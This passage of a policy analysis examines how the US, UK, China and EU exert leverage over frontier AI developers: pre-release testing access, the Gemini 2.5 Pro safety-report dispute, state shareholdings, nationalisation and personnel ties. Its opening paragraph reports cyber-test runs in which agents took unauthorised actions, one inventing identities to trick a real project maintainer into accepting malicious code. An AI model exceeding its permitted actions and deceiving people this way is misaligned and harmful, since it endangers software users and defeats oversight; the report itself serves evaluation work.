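A third case arose from the institute's own tests. In the summer of 2026, according to Ticong, its researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, so the result did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic responded by tightening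 containment and monitoring, but it also paused some external cyber evaluations, which probably reduced outsiders' access to its models for a time.

### Washington's request to keep models from British testers

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without first showing it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Anthropic had also restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to US organisations, but had let the institute test it.

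A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The same White House office had helped slow the launch of GPT-5.6 in June. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it standing policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The claim of a standing policy is hard to reconcile with Britain's earlier access to Mythos 5.

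The request lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, though neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). According to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the change behind the scenes (as cited in Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

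This is close to a test of British leverage, because the institute had the same skills and agreements in August as in September. Before the request, there was perhaps a 90% chance that Anthropic would give it a new model before release. The chance would have been almost zero if Britain had shown no interest, since companies rarely send unreleased models to governments that have not asked for them. Britain's leverage over access was therefore high, but Anthropic gave up little by meeting the demand. Once Washington objected, that leverage fell almost to zero. Narayan regained the access by persuading another government, which takes a different skill from persuading a developer.

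### What Google promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 organisations, including Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The table compares three of the commitments with Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

| Promise | What Google did | Whether it broke the promise |
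|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Reported internal tests before release; gave the model to the institute only afterwards | Not clearly, because Google could decide what was appropriate |
| Publicly report capabilities and limitations | Published a short model card after 22 days and a fuller one after 34 | Arguably, though the text sets no deadline |
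| Explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess risks | Did not tell reporters whether the institute had tested the model until late August | Probably, unless a general description of its process was enough |

None of the promises guaranteed the British institute access to a model before launch. Companies agreed that when details were too sensitive to publish, they would share them with trusted parties, including their "home governments", which the signatories defined by the location of a company's headquarters. Google signed rather than DeepMind, so the home government was that of the United States.

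### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report, and within days offered it to all users of its free service. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card, which describes a model and its tests, with the production version. Google had some room for this argument because the Seoul text does not define deployment, but a product that hundreds of millions of people can use is deployed in any ordinary sense.

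Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked whether the British or American testing institutes had examined the new Gemini model, and got no answer. Google had shared earlier Gemini models with the British institute. The new model's first model card, published on April 16, had only a brief section on safety. On April 28 Google added a 17-page document that reported significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

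On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter asked Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who tested each model and when.

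*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a spokesperson's reply that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". TIME learned that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, which the spokesperson had not mentioned. Google also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The reply was accurate, but testing that began after the release could not affect the decision to release the model.

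Other developers had also been slow to publish safety reports. In 2025 OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. Being based in Britain made DeepMind an easier target for British politicians, but there is no sign that ministers backed the letter.

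### Whether Google changed its practice

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a model card and safety results, unlike the previous time, according to the newsletter writer thezvi. Its launch announcement mentioned early access for the British institute. That month Google also published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and in December Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers. Google therefore met much of the third demand, but there is no public record that it adopted the signatories' definition of deployment or a fixed timetable.

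The letter probably had little to do with most of this. Google had shared earlier Gemini models with the institute, so it may have returned to its usual practice. In the summer it had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find such evaluators despite reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). Without the letter, there was perhaps a 70% chance that Google would have launched Gemini 3 with a safety report and early access for the institute. The letter might have raised that chance by 5 to 10 percentage points.

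Pressure probably did cause Google's disclosure on August 29, because the company had avoided the question since April and answered it when 60 politicians and a magazine asked together. But answering required only an email, and the journalists may have contributed as much as the politicians.

### Powers that already exist

Ministers have powers that could apply to an AI developer, though Parliament did not design any of them for model safety. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block, unwind or attach conditions to deals in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. AI is one of 17 sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company. Ministers used the Act in 2022 to order the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86% of a factory in Newport.

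The Act currently gives ministers no leverage over DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014, and ministers can review only deals completed since November 12, 2020. An order must also address a risk that the deal itself creates, so ministers could not use one to obtain test results. The Act would matter if Alphabet, Google's parent, sold DeepMind or moved its technology to another company, because the Act can cover intellectual property and transfers within a corporate group.

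The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 offers a more secretive route. It lets the home secretary serve a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the means to carry out surveillance warrants and forbids it to reveal the notice. Early in 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice demanding access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users rather than build that access, and challenged the demand at a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new notice limited to British users.

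This Act might cover chatbot companies, because its definition of a communications service is broad and includes storing messages. Ministers could then require a company to keep users' conversations available to investigators. They would find it much harder to argue that a surveillance power lets them delay a model's release. The secrecy rules would hide any attempt to do so, as Beijing's use of private instructions does in China. The Apple case suggests that a demand under the Act might end with the company removing a feature and Washington taking the company's side.

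The UK has more visible leverage over Google through competition law. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave the company "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose rules of conduct backed by fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The decision covered AI-written answers in search results but left out the Gemini assistant, and the rules deal with competition rather than dangerous capabilities.

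### The missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said during the campaign that he would require companies to share their safety tests. The government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July but did not publish a bill. TIME noted that by February 2025 ministers were reportedly delaying the bill to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

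The UK has since changed prime minister, but the law is the same. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that ministers had not committed to replacing voluntary testing. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Narayan was then preparing amendments to a cybersecurity bill. They would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, but would not require developers to submit models.

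The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always control AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Developers have nothing to comply with until a country turns this diplomatic proposal into a rule.

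### A London laboratory with an American owner

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and it kept its headquarters there after the sale to Google. The location gives Britain access to the laboratory's leaders, a large pool of researchers and jurisdiction over what the company does with British data, but it gives ministers no say over releases. If they objected to a new Gemini model, Alphabet could launch it from California, and Britain has no equivalent of the EU's power to order a general-purpose model off the market. Britain also has no control over the chips, since DeepMind presumably trains on Alphabet's.

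The Telegraph reported that the reversal of Washington's September request restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, American officials had been able to stop a London laboratory from sharing unreleased models with a British government body. But earlier reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no public example of DeepMind withholding a model in those weeks.

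British ministers also want things from DeepMind, so threatening it could bring them the kind of loss Harsanyi describes. According to Google DeepMind (2025), government staff are testing a Gemini-based tool that turns an old planning document into usable data in 40 seconds instead of up to two hours. The December memorandum promises cooperation on science and public services, which ministers would put at risk by confronting the company over one release.

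### Whether expertise buys influence

Some observers think Britain has found a substitute for law. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) suggests that the institute offers an alternative by bringing experts' technical knowledge into government decisions. The institute was the only non-American government body that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos in April, and security experts widely cited the findings it published six days after the announcement. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says companies also have a reason to cooperate, because such institutes hold national security information that developers lack.

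The evidence supports this view for repairs that developers want to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw by itself within a month, and a 90% chance of fixing any flaw it knows about. A report from the institute would raise the chance of a repair from 9% to 90%. Now suppose the institute advises the company to postpone a launch by six months. The company already knows what it would lose, and the advice might raise the chance of a delay from 1% to 3%.

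Expert advice adds to a developer's knowledge but does much less to change its priorities. No company is publicly known to have accepted an expensive recommendation against its own judgement. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that leading laboratories still lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Such security is expensive, and years of contact with experts had not brought the laboratories up to that standard.

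The institute's findings may carry more weight with governments that do have power over developers. In July it joined CAISI, its American counterpart, in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the model failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. Such a result could inform an American export decision or a European investigation, but the leverage would then belong to Washington or Brussels, and Britain would have influence only while they trusted its testers.

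| Entry | Episode record: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Demand | Treat public access as deployment, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's testers and dates. An attempt to compel disclosure, by parliamentarians and not by ministers. |
| Instrument | An open letter that relied on the voluntary Seoul commitments. No legal force. |
| What the firm would have done anyway | Probably returned to earlier testing by the institute and prompt safety reports, partly because of the EU Code. It had already published a longer report on the model in late June. |
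| Response | Denied any breach, named three outside testers, and disclosed that the institute had received the model after release. Gemini 3 came with a safety report and, by Google's account, early access for the institute. |
| Speed | Reply on the day of the letter, almost five months after reporters first asked. Gemini 3 followed in under three months. |
| Cost to each side | Google: bad publicity. British government: almost nothing, since it made no public demand. |
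| Reversal | None on the disclosures. No public sign that Google adopted the definition or the timetable. |
| Court test | None. The commitments are voluntary. |

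## Ownership and personnel ties in the four jurisdictions

Google DeepMind is based in London, but Alphabet owns it, which limits what British ministers can get from it. Evidence from other industries and from China suggests that governments mostly acquire shares in companies they already had power over, and that the shares add much to that power only when they come with a veto or control of the board. Personnel ties between governments and developers are harder to interpret because influence can run in either direction.

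### What a share gives its holder

An ordinary share usually carries a vote on directors and mergers and a claim on any dividends. A shareholder gets a board seat, a veto or access to internal documents only if it has enough votes to secure it, or if a contract or the company's charter grants it.

| Right | What a government can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Help to elect directors and approve mergers | Half of all votes under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill |
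| Board seat | Hear plans early and vote on them | One of three directors at a ByteDance subsidiary |
| Veto | Block the decisions that the agreement lists | The US government's golden share in US Steel |
| Information | See documents that other shareholders do not | Expressly excluded from the US government's deal with Intel |
| Dividends and resale value | Receive money | The same Intel deal |

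In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from subsidies it had already awarded the company, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip factories. The stake gave officials almost no formal say in how Intel is run, because it came with no board seat and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

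The government paid nothing for its share in US Steel, and that share is more useful as a means of control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, Washington required a golden share, a token holding with veto rights, as a condition of approval. The president can block the company from leaving Pittsburgh, moving jobs abroad or closing certain plants early. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that President Trump would use the veto, and the company dropped the plan. It probably would have gone ahead otherwise, so the leverage was perhaps 0.8 or more.

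Officials also put heavy pressure on Intel before the government owned any of it. Trump demanded the chief executive's resignation on August 7, 2025, and the company agreed to the stake 15 days later. The chief executive kept his job. The government had also influenced General Motors before becoming a shareholder. Its chief executive resigned at the government's request in March 2009, while the company was surviving on federal loans, and the Treasury received its 61% holding in July.

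### The talks over a stake in OpenAI

NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in AI developers to Trump in early 2025. Trump took up the idea publicly in June 2026, telling reporters that it would make Americans partners in the AI revolution. On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round.

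OpenAI wanted other leading developers to give up the same share. The shares would go into a public fund resembling the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Trump cabinet had not agreed on this structure. Semafor reported in June that Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to go into Trump Accounts, government-seeded investment accounts for children.

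The legal route to a government stake in OpenAI is unclear. The government's stake in Intel came with subsidies, and its golden share in US Steel came from its power to review foreign takeovers. OpenAI has no comparable subsidy to convert into shares and no foreign buyer seeking approval. Axios expected that a deal would need an act of Congress, even though OpenAI is offering the shares.

A 5% stake would also give officials little control. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation has appointed the company's directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot choose the board. The stake would, however, give the government a reason to be lenient with the company. If a three-month delay to a new model cut OpenAI's value by a hypothetical 2%, or about $17 billion, the government's stake would lose about $850 million on paper.

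That sum is small for a government, but Bessent's version would spread it across millions of family accounts owned by voters. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2% stake would give Washington a financial incentive to help the companies grow. Nat Purser of the consumer group Public Knowledge told NOTUS a government that is both shareholder and regulator has "substantial conflicts of interest". In Harsanyi's terms, the stake would raise the government's cost of using its power without increasing that power.

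The company may gain more from such a deal than the government would. An investor in OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a political move to win the administration's favour. Altman had been promoting the idea for over a year when the 5% offer was reported, so OpenAI's wait at the time for officials to agree to the general release of GPT-5.6 cannot have prompted it. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* treats the offer as a hedge against a much larger stake that Congress might impose.

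Anthropic is not known to have refused to give the government a stake. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company and the administration had not discussed one, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company had written favourably about sovereign wealth funds in a June policy paper, but supporting a public fund does not commit it to handing over shares. Semafor reported that Microsoft and Meta executives were openly unenthusiastic about the idea, and Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google would join.

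The talks had produced no known agreement by early December. When TIME asked Trump in an interview about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Senator Sanders's bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a stake large enough to change what the companies do. The Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax, payable in new shares, on any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half. If the company later gave 10 shares to employees, it would owe the government 10 more. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners' stakes would be halved.

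The government would receive half of every class of share, including any with extra votes. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would first have to split off its AI operations. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and place as many directors on each board as the votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit from other shareholders. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone.

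The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The White House would therefore gain much less leverage than one would expect from the size of the holding. The commission also could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, which might stop it from getting them to slow down together.

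The promised payments are the weakest part of the plan. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year, or $350 billion, would give each American more than $1,000. Sanders said the money would come from dividends. Because the fund would own half of the shares, the companies would have to pay the same amount to their other shareholders, for a total of $700 billion a year. All the companies in the S&P 500 index together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024, and many AI developers make no profit.

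Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders presented it on June 18, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it. Its support crosses party lines. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants the government to take half of the companies, while David Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

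### Legal obstacles to nationalisation

A president who wanted to nationalise a developer would first need a law that allows it, and no current statute clearly does. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so.

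Congress could pass a law authorizing the government to take over an AI developer, and the Constitution would then mainly affect the price. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" but does not otherwise limit what the government can take. If a company had 100 million shares trading at $2, the government could take them all for $200 million. Shareholders could ask a court for more, for instance by arguing that buyers of whole companies normally pay a premium.

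Anthropic went public on November 19, and the Associated Press valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. If the government seized the company, compensation at that value would equal roughly a quarter of annual federal spending. Porcaro argues that the government might get the company for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking at the time of the article. Courts usually ignore a fall in price caused by the threat of seizure, but an earlier export order or contract ban might lower the price for what looks like a separate reason.

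Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, which would be a further problem for a law aimed at the company alone. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" over its positions on AI safety, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

Seizing the shares would also not guarantee that the staff stayed. The government would own the models, contracts and offices, but American courts do not order employees to keep working, and the researchers could resign the next day. A nationalised developer might keep serving its existing models for months while falling behind its rivals.

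Britain has fewer legal barriers. In April 2025 Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers give orders to the Chinese-owned British Steel to keep its blast furnaces running. A similar law could cover DeepMind's London offices, but not Alphabet's chips abroad.

### State capital and Party committees in China

The best-known argument against judging Chinese companies by their shareholders is *Beyond Ownership* (Georgetown Law Journal, 2015), by the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng. It argues that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Large companies of both kinds receive subsidies, benefit from protected markets and carry out government policy. The paper concludes that a company does well by staying close to state power, whoever owns it.

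Milhaupt and Zheng found that 95 of China's 100 largest private companies had a founder or controlling owner who was serving, or had served, in a political body such as a people's congress. The same was true of eight of the ten largest internet companies. These seats may be a reward for success rather than a cause of it, since officials have little reason to invite the owner of a failing company. Milhaupt and Zheng also described the relationship as companies capturing the state, so their evidence does not show that officials always get their way.

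Official holdings in AI developers vary a great deal:

- Zhipu raised at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025 alone.
- China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, is the largest shareholder in iFlytek, which makes the Spark models, with about 10%.
- ByteDance has a state shareholder in only one Beijing subsidiary. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund controlled by the internet regulator, bought 1% of it for about 2 million yuan.
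- Alibaba has a similar 1% state holding in a Guangzhou subsidiary, dating from January 2023.
- DeepSeek had no known state investor when it released R1 in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund.

The 1% holdings work much like golden shares. At the ByteDance subsidiary, the state investor chose one of the three directors, an official with a background in propaganda. The Financial Times reported that the agreement also gave the state a say in mergers, strategy and the choice of the executive responsible for content. ByteDance says the arrangement was a condition of Chinese licences for its news and video services. Both subsidiaries dealt with online content, and neither holding is known to include a veto over the training or release of AI models.

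Beijing could change these companies' behaviour before it held shares in them. In April 2018 regulators shut down a ByteDance joke app for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly the next day and promised to expand the content review team from 6,000 people to 10,000. The state bought its 1% stake three years later. Officials also stopped the flotation of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, both before the state acquired its holding in 2023.

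Beijing's approach to Nvidia's H200 chips is the nearest thing to a test of whether state shareholdings matter, because it covered companies with different owners. Officials held back purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in July 2026 they offered all three limited approvals. If state shareholdings mattered much to this kind of demand, DeepSeek should have had more freedom to resist. However, import approval gives regulators power over every buyer, so ownership might still matter for demands they cannot enforce at the border.

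Party committees are even less useful for telling companies apart. The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and official figures show that 73% of private companies had one at the end of 2017. State-owned companies must take major decisions to their Party committee before the board considers them. No general rule requires this of private companies, whose committees often concentrate on recruitment, study sessions and welfare. ByteDance gave its committee more weight by making the Party secretary the company's editor-in-chief. Such a committee could pass on private instructions, but a regulator could also give them by phone.

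### Mistral and European golden shares

Mistral also has a state shareholder, the public investment bank Bpifrance, which is a minority investor and is not known to have a veto. Bpifrance took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, along with Nvidia and several American venture capital firms. The Dutch equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the round and became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%. ASML's finance director joined Mistral's strategic committee, which advises the company.

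EU law would make it difficult for France to acquire a golden share. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, because it restricted the free movement of capital and gave investors no clear criteria for how ministers would use it. The court allows such rights for genuine security reasons if they are precise and proportionate. France can review a non-European buyer of an AI company under its foreign investment rules, which would protect Mistral from a takeover without the state owning a stake.

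The British government still holds golden shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, mainly to limit foreign control, but it has no share of any kind in DeepMind.

### People who move between governments and developers

The table lists only a selection of public examples from each jurisdiction. Companies tend to publicize the appointment of a famous former minister more than that of a mid-level official who may know more about the regulator's work.

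| Jurisdiction | Person | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Paul Nakasone, former director of the National Security Agency | Joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 |
| United States | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Led the government's cost-cutting programme from January to May 2025 |
| United States | Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief | Became lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve in June 2025 |
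| United States | Chris Liddell, former deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House | Joined Anthropic's board in February 2026 |
| China | Liu Qingfeng, chairman of iFlytek | Has served as a deputy to the National People's Congress |
| China | Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | Attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and President Xi Jinping in February |
| European Union | Cédric O, former French minister for digital affairs | Became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral in 2023 |
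| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak, former prime minister | Became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | George Osborne, former chancellor | Joined OpenAI in December 2025 to work with governments |
| United Kingdom | Geoffrey Irving, former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind | Became a leading scientist at the AI Security Institute |

OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined its board and 17 months before Weil joined the Army Reserve, so neither appointment can have caused the change. More probably, OpenAI had decided it wanted defence work and then looked for people who understood it.

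Cédric O's case is closer to a company influencing a government. In 2023 he publicly warned that the draft AI Act could cripple European start-ups, and that November France, Germany and Italy proposed voluntary codes instead of binding rules for the most general models. He probably had little effect on the French position, because France wanted a national champion in AI anyway and two other governments agreed with it. His influence did not decide the outcome, since the final Act contained binding rules.

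A summons to meet a leader is a different kind of tie, because the leader chooses the guests. Liang met Li on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the invitation cannot have been a response to the model's worldwide success. Xi's meeting four weeks later included Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who had largely disappeared from public life after the Ant affair. Baidu's shares fell about 7% that day when its founder did not appear among the guests. Investors evidently thought official favour was worth a lot of money, which gives founders reason to seek it even if officials make no explicit demand.

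Several studies have measured the value of such connections, though none covers AI developers. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) examined Senate-confirmed appointments to the US Defense Department under six administrations. The share prices of the appointees' former employers rose when the news came out, and share prices also rose when companies hired former officials. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that American lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients were apparently paying for the connection as well as the lobbyist's knowledge.

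Chinese evidence suggests that the state can benefit at the company's expense. Joseph Fan, T.J. Wong and Tianyu Zhang (2007) studied 790 partly privatised companies, about 27% of which had chief executives who were current or former officials. Over the three years after listing, those companies' shares did almost 18% worse than the others'. Connected managers may have served officials' aims instead of shareholders', or officials may have placed their people in companies with worse prospects. All three studies measure financial outcomes, so they show who gains from a tie but not how likely a company is to obey the government.

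### Both signs against the cases

| Company and government | Government's shares | Personnel ties | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, United States | None | Former officials on the board and staff | Refused the Pentagon's terms; obeyed the export order |
| OpenAI, United States | None; 5% under discussion | Former NSA director on the board | Delayed GPT-5.6 on request |
| DeepSeek, China | None known in early 2025 | Founder met Xi and Li | Reportedly tried to train on Huawei chips, then returned to Nvidia |
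| Meta, China (over Manus) | None | None known | Gave up Manus |
| Google DeepMind, United Kingdom | None | Former staff at the AI Security Institute | Shared models voluntarily; gave no fixed timetable for safety reports |

China had no shares in Meta and no known personnel ties to it, yet its leverage in the Manus case was about 0.8 to 0.9. The US government's leverage through its export order was above 0.9, although it owned no shares in the company. Legal orders and control over people or sales explain these results better than ownership does. The table cannot rule out some effect from a large voting stake, because no government in it had one.

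Personnel ties did little to protect Anthropic. Liddell joined its board two weeks before Trump banned its products from federal agencies. The company had also hired Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Trump officials may have counted such hires against it. The study of lobbyists suggests that a former official's connections lose much of their value when the other party takes power.

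Musk's ties are harder to assess. The Justice Department supported his companies in court twice in 2026, over X's European fine and xAI's power plant. This looks like a result of his closeness to Trump, but the administration was already punishing European officials who had regulated other American platforms. Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a quarrel in June 2025, days after Musk left his post, so the connection did not give him lasting protection.

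Ownership of a developer matters more when the owner is a foreign company, as with Alphabet and DeepMind. Meta's purchase of Manus would likewise have given a California company final authority over a Chinese-founded team. Beijing therefore has a reason to block such a sale even if it doesn't want to own the company.
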